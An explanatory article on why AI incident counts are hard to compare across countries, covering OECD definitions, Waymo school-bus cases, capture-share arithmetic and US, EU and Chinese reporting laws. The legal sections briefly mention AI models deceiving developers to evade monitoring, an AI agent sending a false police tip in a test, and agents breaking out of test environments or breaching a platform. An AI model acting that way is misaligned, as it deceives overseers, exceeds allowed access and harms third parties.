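# Comparing AI safety performance across jurisdictions with incompatible reporting rules

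## What counts as an AI incident, and how one becomes a statistic

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an artificial intelligence (AI) system leads to harm. Examples include a driverless car injuring a pedestrian and a fraud that succeeds through a cloned voice. Governments, companies and researchers keep records of such events to prevent repeats and to judge how safe AI systems are. Some people also use the records to compare countries, which is difficult because each country sets its own rules on which events must be reported and how much of the reported information the public sees.

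### The basic terms

Much of the field takes its definitions from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) lists four kinds of harm that make an event an AI incident: injury or damage to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. The AI system may cause the harm directly or indirectly, and misuse counts as well as malfunction. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance in which an AI system could plausibly lead to an incident.

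The driverless taxis of Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, provide an example of each. In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm (a folding stop sign) extended. In 2025 Waymo reported a software fault to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In certain circumstances, a car that had stopped for a school bus would set off again before the bus had switched off its lights or folded in its arm. The fault was a hazard even when no school bus was nearby.

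On September 22, 2025, in Atlanta, a Waymo car with no safety operator on board drove around the front of a stopped school bus and down its left side while children were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports no crash or injury, so this was a near miss, an event that almost caused harm but did not. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) records minor injuries, which are enough to make the collision an AI incident. The definition requires harm, whether or not the car drove badly, which NHTSA opened an investigation to find out.

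Organizations draw the line between hazards and incidents in different places. The OECD's *Stocktaking for the Development of an AI Incident Definition* (2023) describes how its expert group first put near misses in a separate category between the two. The group later merged them into hazards because it saw no objective way to determine when a hazard had come close to causing harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that the AI Incident Database, a public collection run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, includes near harm and alleged harm in its definition of an incident. The Atlanta pass is therefore a hazard under the OECD's definition and an incident under the database's. US aviation rules use "incident" differently again, to mean an occurrence other than an accident that affects or could affect safety, which excludes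 the most serious events.

A reporting regime is the set of rules in one jurisdiction on who must report what, to whom, by when, and what the authority publishes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists other ways regimes vary, including whether reporters can stay anonymous and what happens after a report comes in. The US national regime for automated driving is NHTSA's Standing General Order. It requires the manufacturers and operators named in it to report certain crashes on public roads, according to a 2026 NHTSA notice, and the duty begins when the company receives notice of the crash. Waymo told NHTSA about the Santa Monica collision on the day it happened and filed the required report five days later.

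The reporting threshold is the set of conditions an event must meet before the regime requires a report. The Standing General Order requires a report only after a crash, so Waymo had no duty under it to report the Atlanta pass. NHTSA's file on that event lists no report from the manufacturer, and the investigation began with a media story. Other fields have set lower thresholds. International aviation rules require near misses to be investigated under a no-blame principle, and *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) proposes this as a precedent for AI.

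The last term, exposure, means the amount of use during which incidents could occur. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as "the opportunity for harm to occur". Waymo's exposure is usually measured in miles. Its cars had driven more than 100 million by July 2025 and were adding about two million each week. NHTSA knew of only one case of a Waymo car passing a bus, but it judged the likelihood of earlier similar events to be high, based on the miles driven and what it had learned from talking to Waymo.

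### From an event to a published figure

An event becomes a statistic only if someone notices it, links it to an AI system, judges that it meets the reporting threshold and reports it, and the authority then publishes it. Some events drop out at each step.

Whether an incident is noticed depends heavily on who is watching. In Austin, Texas, at least one of the school buses that Waymo cars passed had cameras on its stop arms, which record vehicles that fail to stop. By early January 2026 the school district knew of 20 illegal passes by Waymo cars that school year, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026). A district without cameras would presumably have known of fewer, even with the same cars on the same roads. Manufacturers can take weeks to learn of even fatal crashes. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting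 for Automated Driving Systems* describes how Ford learned of one in San Antonio two weeks later, from a social media post, and of another in Philadelphia after a month, when federal investigators contacted the company.

Automated monitors also miss many failures in software that runs in data centres, which should be easier to watch. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that some harms, such as emotional dependency and subtle persuasion, build up slowly and rarely produce an event that anyone could report.

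The next step is to connect the event with an AI system, which can be hard. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of the Austin passes, on January 12, 2026. It is a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It asked a remote assistance agent in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. A person filling in a form could reasonably attribute the Waymo pass to human error, although the OECD's phrase "directly or indirectly" seems wide enough to cover it.

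When a privately owned car crashes, there may be no evidence linking the crash to the car's automation. NHTSA cautions in its notes on the crash data that many vehicles with Level 2 systems, which steer and brake while a human driver supervises, have only a limited ability to record whether the automation was engaged. The manufacturer may not learn of the crash unless the owner reports it.

Deciding whether an event meets the threshold takes interpretation, even with a written definition. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* collects and labels news reports automatically. In December 2026 it listed a romance scam in Taiwan that used AI-generated photographs. Bank staff and police stepped in before the 81-year-old target lost any money. Near misses are hazards under the OECD's own definitions, but the monitor labelled the case an incident, even though its entry described the harm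 as "narrowly averted". Whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many is also an open problem, according to Sidhu and colleagues. The Austin passes, for example, could be recorded as 20 events or as one software fault.

A legal duty to report incidents does not guarantee that they are reported. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025), into whether it was properly receiving the crash reports it requires. Participants in the OECD's workshops worried that mandatory reporting might discourage companies from volunteering anything beyond what is required, which would leave near misses unrecorded.

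The last step is publication. NHTSA's *SGO 2021 01 Data Element Definitions* states that companies' reports may be incomplete or unverified, that the published files contain redactions, and that one crash may have several reports, so counting reports can overstate the number of crashes. In the European Union, a total may never appear. Mengesha and colleagues note that reports under the EU AI Act go to different parts of the EU system, with no mandate to consolidate them or share them with the public.

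Incidents can also reach a regulator through news coverage rather than the official steps, as the Atlanta pass reached NHTSA. Public databases depend on news coverage, which distorts them in other ways. Mengesha and colleagues find that such databases favour acute, dramatic events reported in English. The number of cases behind each entry also varies widely. When they searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. By their count, the two entries covered two cases and the 12 covered between 10,014 and 110,025, because some entries described large groups of users.

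### Harm, reliability and the number of reports

People who argue about AI safety often confuse three quantities. Harm is the injuries, deaths, lost money and violated rights that people suffer. Reliability is how often a system fails at its task, whether or not anyone is harmed. The number of reports is how many times someone completed the steps above.

Waymo's statement of December 5, 2025 contained the first two quantities. Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reported that the company announced a recall because its cars had repeatedly failed to slow or stop fully for school buses. In the same statement, Waymo claimed that its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. That figure is Waymo's own, but it is compatible with the recall, since a fleet can injure few pedestrians and still be unreliable at one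 task that matters a great deal to parents. The third quantity was zero because the crash-reporting order required no reports for the Atlanta pass.

The rest of this case shows how hard it is to interpret a count of reports. Two days before that statement, the regulator had written to Waymo to look for other events like the Atlanta one, in NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). In November 2026 it opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the reported passes had come after November 17, 2025, the date by which Waymo said its corrected software was fully in place, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, an entry in an online register of AI cases.

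The fix may have failed, and the passes after that date show at least that the problem persisted. The fact that most of the passes came after the fix is weaker evidence, because nearly a year of driving followed it, and by then a school district and two federal agencies were looking for such events. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count depends on people's readiness to observe and report, the amount of exposure, and the frequency of harm per unit of exposure.

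NHTSA's crash data do not include the figures needed to distinguish between these. When NHTSA first released the data in 2022, it explained that manufacturers held the numbers on fleet size and miles driven and did not report them to the agency. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, asked for standardised reporting of miles travelled after using the crash reports to compare driverless cars with human drivers.

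Counts of AI incidents in general raise the same problem on a larger scale. In *TIME* magazine, Booth (2026) cited figures from the AI Incident Database as evidence that AI's potential for harm had become clearer. Reports rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the total for 2024. The OECD's monitor, which draws on a different set of news sources, shows incidents getting more media attention but shrinking as a share of all AI news. Both trends can be true, but neither shows whether an hour of using AI became more or less dangerous, because AI use also grew over the period and nobody counted the hours of use.

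### Who compares countries, and why

Regulators have the most practical reason to look abroad. A government deciding whether to admit driverless taxis, and on what terms, would like to know what went wrong in the places that admitted them first. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, say a main purpose of common reporting is to learn from harms elsewhere before they happen again at home. When buyers such as hospitals and city transport departments choose between an American product and a Chinese one, they mostly need to know how reliably each does the job, and national totals are of little help with that.

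Investors want to know which companies carry risks that have not yet appeared in their accounts. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), whose full title includes the phrase "what 1,901 AI incidents reveal," is an example of work on this question.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matched those incidents with the risks companies disclose in filings to the US securities regulator. The study covers only companies that file with that regulator, and according to the paper, incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking firms. OpenAI, a private company and therefore outside the sample, was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. That could reflect poor safety, but heavy use and press coverage would produce the same result.

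Counting incidents by country in the OECD's monitor is a poor way to judge whether the United States or China builds safer AI. The monitor held about 19,660 incidents and hazards in early December 2026, and most of the recent ones were tagged with a country, but a count of the tags would mainly measure news coverage, not where AI does harm. One entry under China combined a plan by Samsung, a South Korean company, to unveil a humanoid robot with proposed Chinese rules on emotional attachment to robots and a Chinese arms maker's military robots. An entry under the United Kingdom recorded a speech in Doha by the head of MI6, the British foreign intelligence service. Neither entry involved any actual harm.

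The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, published in November 2026 and co-led from Beijing and Cambridge, is a more careful comparison. It uses 22 indicators to assess how well prepared 24 countries are to govern advanced AI, and states that the results should not be read as a ranking. One of the weakest areas was incident reporting and near-miss sharing, where fewer than 30% of the countries had relatively stable arrangements.

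## When a gap in reported incidents shows a gap in safety

Anyone who compares incident counts should first state the claim they are meant to support, because some claims need much less data than others. The easiest to support is a lower bound, such as "AI systems injured at least this many people in this country last year". A trend compares one country with its own past. A ranking of countries or AI developers is harder to support, because different people noticed and reported the incidents in each case, often under different rules.

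Mengesha and colleagues offer a template for stating the claim precisely: among a given group facing a given opportunity for harm, how many events of a given kind happen per period? Filling it in requires choices that aren't visible in a headline figure. For Waymo's school bus problem, the opportunity for harm could be every mile driven or only the encounters with a stopped school bus. A fleet that worked mostly at night would meet few stopped school buses, so its rate per mile could be very low even if it failed at most of those encounters.

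A bound requires a list of real events that fit the definition, each counted once, but no figure for exposure or estimate of what went unreported. Compiling that list still takes work. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about the problem in general, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. A bound based on so few cases can be correct but nearly useless. Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's published figures and data on chatbot use to estimate that about 4 million US conversations in 2025 fitted the description.

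Ranking developers is also difficult because one company may build a model and another may sell a product based on it. *Whose Risks Count?* links each incident to the provider and the deployer of the AI system, but not to the supplier of a component such as a general-purpose model. Including suppliers did not change the results, but the study was about corporate disclosure. A ranking of model developers could depend heavily on whether suppliers are included.

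### From the true rate to the published count

A simple formula connects the three factors behind a raw count:

published count = exposure × true rate × capture share

The true rate is the number of events per unit of exposure, under one definition applied to every country in the comparison. The capture share is the fraction of those events that ends up in the published count. It is itself a product, because an event has to pass every step on the way to publication:

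capture share = share meeting the threshold × share detected × share reported × share published

Each share applies to the events that remain after the previous step, so moderate losses compound quickly. If each of four steps keeps 80% of events, 41% remain at the end. Mengesha and colleagues divide the path into six filters instead of four and also conclude that the biases multiply.

Dividing the published count by exposure gives the reported rate, which equals the true rate times the capture share. For two countries, A and B, it follows that:

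reported rate in A ÷ reported rate in B = (true rate in A ÷ true rate in B) × (capture share in A ÷ capture share in B)

The ratio of two countries' true incident rates is the ratio of their reported rates divided by the ratio of their capture shares, where a capture share is the fraction of a country's incidents that it publishes. The comparison can work even when capture shares are low. If both countries publish 5% of their incidents, the ratio of reported rates equals the ratio of true rates.

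An invented example shows how wrong the reported ratio can be when the shares differ. Both countries publish every report they receive, so the last share is 1 for each.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of AI systems | 10 million | 10 million |
| True events | 50 | 100 |
| Share meeting the threshold | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Share of those detected | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Share of those reported | 0.9 | 0.5 |
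| Share of those published | 1 | 1 |
| Capture share | 0.648 | 0.09 |
| Published count (on average) | 32.4 | 9 |

B looks 3.6 times safer than A in reported incidents, but it is actually twice as dangerous. Reports capture 64.8% of incidents in A and only 9% in B, so A's capture share is 7.2 times B's. Dividing the reported A-to-B ratio of 3.6 by 7.2 gives a true ratio of 0.5.

Capture shares can differ even more than this in practice. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) collects studies of what share of road injuries reach police records. In Hong Kong, the police recorded 57.5 to 59.9% of crashes that required hospital care, but only about a third of those involving children and cyclists. In Hyderabad, only 2.3% of non-fatal injuries treated in outpatient clinics reached the police. Those injuries were presumably milder, which must explain part of the difference. Still, comparing the two sets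 of police records without adjustment would ignore a roughly 25-fold difference in capture shares.

Events can also go uncounted because no report on them is published, even in aviation, which has long-established international rules on accident investigation. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites a working paper from the Assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency. Of 269 commercial accidents between 2018 and 2023, only 57% had a published final report. The working paper attributes the gap to limited capacity and uneven compliance in several states. A count of published reports could therefore make the states with the weakest investigators look safest.

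Collecting more of the same counts does not reveal what share of incidents each jurisdiction captures. *Multivariate Hierarchical Frameworks for Modelling Delayed Reporting in Count Data* (2019) explains that, without any observations of the true count, a statistical model cannot distinguish a high reporting rate and few events from a low reporting rate and many events. According to *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018), a model also cannot determine by itself whether a factor that varies with the counts affects the events or the reporting. Suppose that countries with heavy fines for late reports published more AI incidents. The fines might have improved reporting, or governments might have introduced them where AI had already done the most harm. Choosing between these explanations requires information from outside the counts, such as a survey of victims.

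### Bounds on the true ratio

An analyst who does not know the capture shares may still be confident that they lie within some range, and that range can be enough to rank the jurisdictions. Economists call this approach partial identification. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) describes it as the analysis of bounds that follow from imperfect data and "weak but credible assumptions".

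Suppose again that A reports 3.6 times as many incidents per use as B, and that both capture shares lie between 0.3 and 0.9. A's capture share could then be anywhere from one third of B's to three times B's. Dividing 3.6 by these two extremes gives a true ratio between 1.2 and 10.8. A is more dangerous than B across this whole range, but the size of the gap is very uncertain.

If each country's capture share could lie anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9, the ratio of the shares could range from one ninth to 9, and the true ratio from 0.4 to 32.4. Either country could then be the more dangerous one. The ranking holds when the reported ratio is larger than the highest plausible capture share divided by the lowest. Chance adds to the uncertainty when counts are as small as B's 9.

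*Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error* (VanderWeele and Li, 2018) proves a more general version of this rule for medical research, which also covers false reports. Measurement error can fully explain a ratio of 3.6 only if A is at least 3.6 times as likely as B to record an event that happened, or at least 3.6 times as likely to record one that did not. False reports matter because harmless uses of AI vastly outnumber harmful ones. In the invented example, one false report per million uses would add 10 incidents to B's count and more than double it.

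The lower end of the range is harder to defend than the upper end. B's capture share in the example was 0.09. An analyst who assumed that it was at least 0.3 would have correctly calculated from that assumption that A was at least 1.2 times as dangerous as B, when A was in fact half as dangerous.

Manski and Molinari (2020) faced the same difficulty in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*. Confirmed cases gave them a lower bound on infections, but an upper bound was much harder to find. By April 6, 2020, Illinois had tested only about 0.5% of its population, and the data alone could not rule out that nearly everyone else had been infected. Most tested people had qualified for a test by having symptoms or contact with a case, so Manski and Molinari assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people. This lowered the upper bound for Illinois to 51.7%.

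The ranges for Illinois (0.1 to 51.7%), New York (0.8 to 64.5%) and Italy (0.3 to 51.0%) were still too wide for a ranking because they overlap almost completely. The method was more useful for estimating the death rate among infected Italians, which it put at no more than 8.6%, well below the 12.5% among confirmed cases.

A gap in reported incidents can show which country is safer, even without a numerical range for the share of events each country captures, if we can assume that the country with fewer reports captures at least as large a share as the other. If B had the broader threshold and the better detection, reporting and publication, and A still reported 3.6 times as many incidents per use, then A would be at least 3.6 times as dangerous. If the country with fewer reports also has the weaker regime, as in the invented example, the true ratio is at most 3.6, and either country could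 be more dangerous. Comparing the thresholds only requires reading the rules, but judging which country detects and reports a larger share of its incidents requires evidence.

A gap in true rates may still not mean that one country's systems are worse, because that country might use them for harder tasks or in worse weather. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026), which proposes bounds of this kind for AI incident databases, also gives a formula for how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to explain the gap. For a ratio R, the formula is R + √(R(R − 1)), which is about 6.7 when R is 3.6. Bad weather, for example, could explain the whole gap only if it were at least 6.7 times as common in A and made incidents at least 6.7 times as likely. An effect that large seems unlikely for weather, but more plausible for the difference between a chatbot that helps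 with homework and one that people turn to in a crisis.

### Whether two countries measure the same thing

Survey researchers who compare countries have worried about this kind of problem for longer. Before comparing average levels of trust or depression, they commonly test for measurement invariance, meaning that people with the same underlying level have the same expected score regardless of group. *Measurement Invariance* (Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) introduces the idea for comparisons across countries and over time.

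The traditional test has three levels, which *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* describes for a depression questionnaire. Configural invariance requires the questions to measure the same thing in every group. Without it, according to the paper, scores can't be compared. Metric invariance requires a given difference in depression to change the answers by the same amount in every group. Scalar invariance also requires the answers to have the same starting point, so that equally depressed people get equal scores.

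The three levels of measurement invariance all have counterparts in incident reporting. If one country counts injuries and another counts complaints, the comparison fails at the configural level, and no range of values for the capture share, the fraction of incidents that get reported, can correct it. The capture share belongs to the metric level because it determines how much the published rate rises when the true rate rises. False reports belong to the scalar level because they would give even a country with no harm a count above zero.

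Some researchers think the full test is too strict. In *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, Bratt argues that invariance is valuable but not strictly necessary for every comparison. In data on social and political trust from 546,954 people in 39 countries, simple scores averaged by country were practically indistinguishable from those from a more elaborate statistical model.

Incident data deserve less confidence than these survey answers, because a single programme collected the answers, whereas each country writes its own reporting rules. The bounds still support Bratt's general point that a ranking can hold when capture shares are unequal, as long as they are closer together than the reported rates.

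### When a trend survives

The same formula applies to one country in two different years. If the capture share stays the same, it cancels out, and the proportional change in the reported rate equals the proportional change in the true rate, even if the share is tiny or unknown. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they argue that stable biases cancel over time if the measurement method stays fixed. It also lets us compare whether incidents per use are falling faster in country A than in country B, even if their reporting regimes are very different. Each country's capture share must stay steady, but the two shares can be far apart.

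Incident counts still need to be adjusted for how much people use the systems. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that US conversations in which people sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot responded harmfully rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, but the harmful share fell from 60% to about 33%. After allowing for uncertainty, they give a weight of 58.6% to this pattern of growing use and falling risk, and 9.8% to both growing. The remaining 31.6% covers cases too close to call. The estimated improvement is less certain than those percentages might suggest because it relies largely on OpenAI's own assessment of its models' responses, which Mengesha and colleagues extended to other companies' chatbots.

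When a reporting rule changes on a known date, counts from before and after that date are not directly comparable. If country A in the invented example raised its threshold so that 40% of events met it instead of 80%, its published count would drop from 32.4 to 16.2 with no change in safety. The United States made such a change on June 16, 2025, when an amendment to its crash-reporting order took effect. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the amendment added a property damage threshold for less severe crashes involving automated driving systems. It also ended most cases of several companies reporting the same crash. Both changes would lower the number of reports even if the cars crashed just as often. An analyst can make part of the series comparable by matching duplicate reports and counting only severe crashes, such as those in which an airbag deployed.

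Gradual changes in reporting are harder to spot. England's national system for reporting patient safety incidents received 66,931 reports from acute hospitals between 2003 and 2005, and 1,093,091 in 2013 alone. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) attributes the growth to the spread of the system, government emphasis on safety and the willingness of staff to report. Nobody would mistake so large an increase for a collapse in care, but people could easily misread a 30% rise with the same causes as a decline in safety.

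Accidents can also change how much people report. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* cites a study of US commercial aviation in which past accidents helped to predict later numbers of voluntary reports. Reports could therefore rise after a year with many accidents even if safety has not got worse. News coverage can also distort a trend. Coverage per fatal air accident grew between 1996 and 2017, while such accidents became rarer.

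It is unclear whether the share of AI incidents that gets reported is rising or falling. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two opposing effects in the AI Incident Database. Growing public interest in AI brings in more reports, but journalists may stop covering individual failures as AI becomes routine. The paper suggests that growing under-reporting "heavily dominates". If so, the rising number of reports would understate the rise in incidents.

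### The case against comparing at all

Many experts on incident data advise against such comparisons altogether. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, funds a confidential system through which pilots, controllers and mechanics can voluntarily report safety problems in return for limited immunity from penalties. The FAA warns that these reports should not generally be used to determine distributions or trends, though they may be very effective for identifying hazards. Writing about the first year of the US crash data, the National Law Review concluded that nobody could use them to compare manufacturers' safety without exposure figures. NHTSA adds that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes simply because it learns of more.

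The English hospital study is the best evidence for this view. Howell and colleagues compared hospital trusts' reporting rates in 2011 with other measures of quality and found almost no correlation with mortality (−0.01). Reporting rates were higher where staff said their trust encouraged reporting (0.26) and lower where staff said the trust punished people involved in incidents (−0.18). These correlations are weak, and mortality is a crude measure of safety, but nothing in the results suggests that hospitals with fewer reports are safer. Howell and colleagues recommend against judging hospitals by their reporting rates.

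Rankings can also discourage the reporting they rely on if a regulator counts every report against a hospital, company or country. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* cites interviews in which pilots operating in Greece gave fear of blame and career damage as reasons for not reporting.

These are good reasons not to treat a raw count as a safety score, but they do not rule out every comparison. A ranking of the English hospitals would have failed the test described above. The median trust filed 5.87 reports per 100 admissions, and the middle half of trusts spanned only about two reports per 100, so the rate at the top of that group was roughly 1.4 times the rate at the bottom. A modest difference in willingness to report could easily explain this gap. It would be much harder to explain a tenfold gap between two countries with similar reporting thresholds and known exposure that way.

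Criminologists have long had the same problem, since many victims never go to the police. *Surveying Residential Burglaries* (2012) points out that treating differences in recorded crime as differences in actual crime makes the strong assumption that victims are equally likely to report everywhere or in every year. The paper calculates bounds instead. If the police record 1,000 burglaries and 57.3% of victims report them, about 1,745 took place. A range of reporting rates gives a range of burglaries, and two cities clearly differ if their ranges do not overlap.

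Sometimes the data cannot support a claim that one jurisdiction is safer than another. Mengesha and colleagues recommend abstaining when experts' plausible range for a quantity spans more than two orders of magnitude. That limit is also sensible for capture shares, the fractions of incidents that get reported. If two jurisdictions' capture shares could differ by a factor of 100, only a reported ratio above 100 would settle their ranking. But if analysts refuse every comparison, governments will still decide whether to admit foreign systems and may fall back on raw counts or reputation.

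The table sets out what each type of claim requires and what most often undermines it.

| Claim | Conditions it needs | What commonly defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| At least N incidents happened in a country | Every counted event is real, fits the definition and appears once | Duplicates, general news stories, near misses recorded as harm |
| Incidents per use rose or fell in one country | Exposure in both periods; a steady capture share | A new threshold, better detection, a surge of press interest |
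| Incidents per use are falling faster in A than in B | Exposure for both countries in both periods; a steady capture share in each, even if the levels differ | A rule change in either country |
| A has more incidents per use than B | One definition; exposure in both; a reported ratio larger than the highest plausible ratio of capture shares | No credible lower limit on a capture share |
| A has X times as many incidents per use as B | One definition; exposure in both; an estimate of the ratio of capture shares | Estimates of unreported incidents that are too rough |
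| A's systems are less safe than B's | A higher true rate in A; similar tasks and operating conditions, or a correction for the differences | Harder tasks, worse weather or more vulnerable users in A |
| One developer's systems are less safe than another's | The same conditions as for a comparison of countries' systems; a rule for assigning incidents when several companies are involved | Differences in fame, reach and the ability to detect failures |

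## What the reporting laws of the US, the EU and China require

The first limit on a country's capture share is its reporting threshold, which is set out in law. The main laws regulate different things. California, New York and Illinois regulate frontier developers, the companies that train the largest AI models. The EU AI Act imposes one duty for high-risk systems, which do sensitive jobs such as screening job applicants, and another for general-purpose models with systemic risk. The second group includes the models the three states regulate and some smaller ones. China requires network operators to report cybersecurity incidents, whether or not AI was involved. The US federal government told AI companies in October 2026 to report incidents and is still designing the process.

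| Regime | Who must report | Which events | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations | Death or injury from loss of control or from access to model weights; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
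| New York, RAISE Act; Illinois, SB 315 (both from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Essentially the same as California | 72 hours | State authorities | New York: yearly report from an oversight office | New York: up to $1 million for a first violation |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (postponed to 2027 and 2028) | Providers, and in some cases deployers | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority | No routine publication | Set by member states |
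| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk (since August 2025) | Providers of models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, unless exempted | The same four harms; the Code of Practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | EU AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | No routine publication | Up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
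| US federal process (since October 2026) | AI developers | Breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and models acting without instructions | Immediate, with no fixed number of days | Federal government | Not settled | None stated |
| China, cybersecurity incidents (since November 2025) | Network operators | Harm to networks, systems or data, from the "relatively major" grade upwards | 1 to 4 hours | Cyberspace authorities; for critical infrastructure, its regulator and the police | No routine publication | Under existing laws, heavier for concealment |

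### One definition in three US states

SB 53 applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require harm. The first is death or bodily injury caused by loss of control of a model. The second is death or bodily injury that follows unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, which requires more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon.

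The fourth kind requires no harm. A developer must report when its model deceives it to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during tests designed to provoke it does not count.

The reporting section of the law, which CounselStack reproduces, requires a report to include only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Members of the public can also file reports. The Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the deadline shortens to 24 hours and the developer must report to an appropriate authority, such as the police.

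The 15 days run from discovery, so a developer does not miss the deadline by being slow to notice an incident. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during a test in July 2026. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October. Even a law that covered this event could have counted the report as on time, although the police complained of a delay of about two months.

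Outsiders will see very little of what California collects. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 1, 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. This section of the law does not require a breakdown by type or severity, so a total of three could mean three deaths or three models that deceived their developers. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on the law from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, discusses early choices such as how officials should triage incident information.

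The penalty clause applies only to large developers, those with revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but the clause sets no fine if they don't.

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that New York and Illinois shorten the deadline to 72 hours but use essentially California's definition. The same few companies will therefore report the same events to three states. Anyone who adds up the three totals could count one event three times, and anonymised figures would make the duplicates hard to find.

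The shared definition is also narrow. Fischer and Presta write that no breakout (an AI agent leaving its test environment) has clearly met it so far. California officials took the same view of OpenAI agents' 2026 breach of the AI platform Hugging Face.

Federal rules could also lower California's published incident count without any change in safety. SB 53 lets the state's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are equivalent to SB 53's or stricter. A developer may then follow the federal standards instead, even if the document requires no report to California. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would override all three states' incident-reporting rules, according to *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, a July 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong.

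### The EU's two duties

Under the EU AI Act, an incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of the four harms in the table. There is no minimum number of victims, so one death is enough. The Act does not say how to measure "serious" harm, so national authorities may interpret it differently. An EU-wide total would then combine up to 27 slightly different thresholds.

The provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. A deployer, such as a hospital or an employer, must tell the provider and the authority if it identifies a serious incident. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than the deadline. It can file an incomplete report first and add to it later. EU legislators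 agreed in May 2026 to postpone the high-risk rules on which this duty depends, to December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

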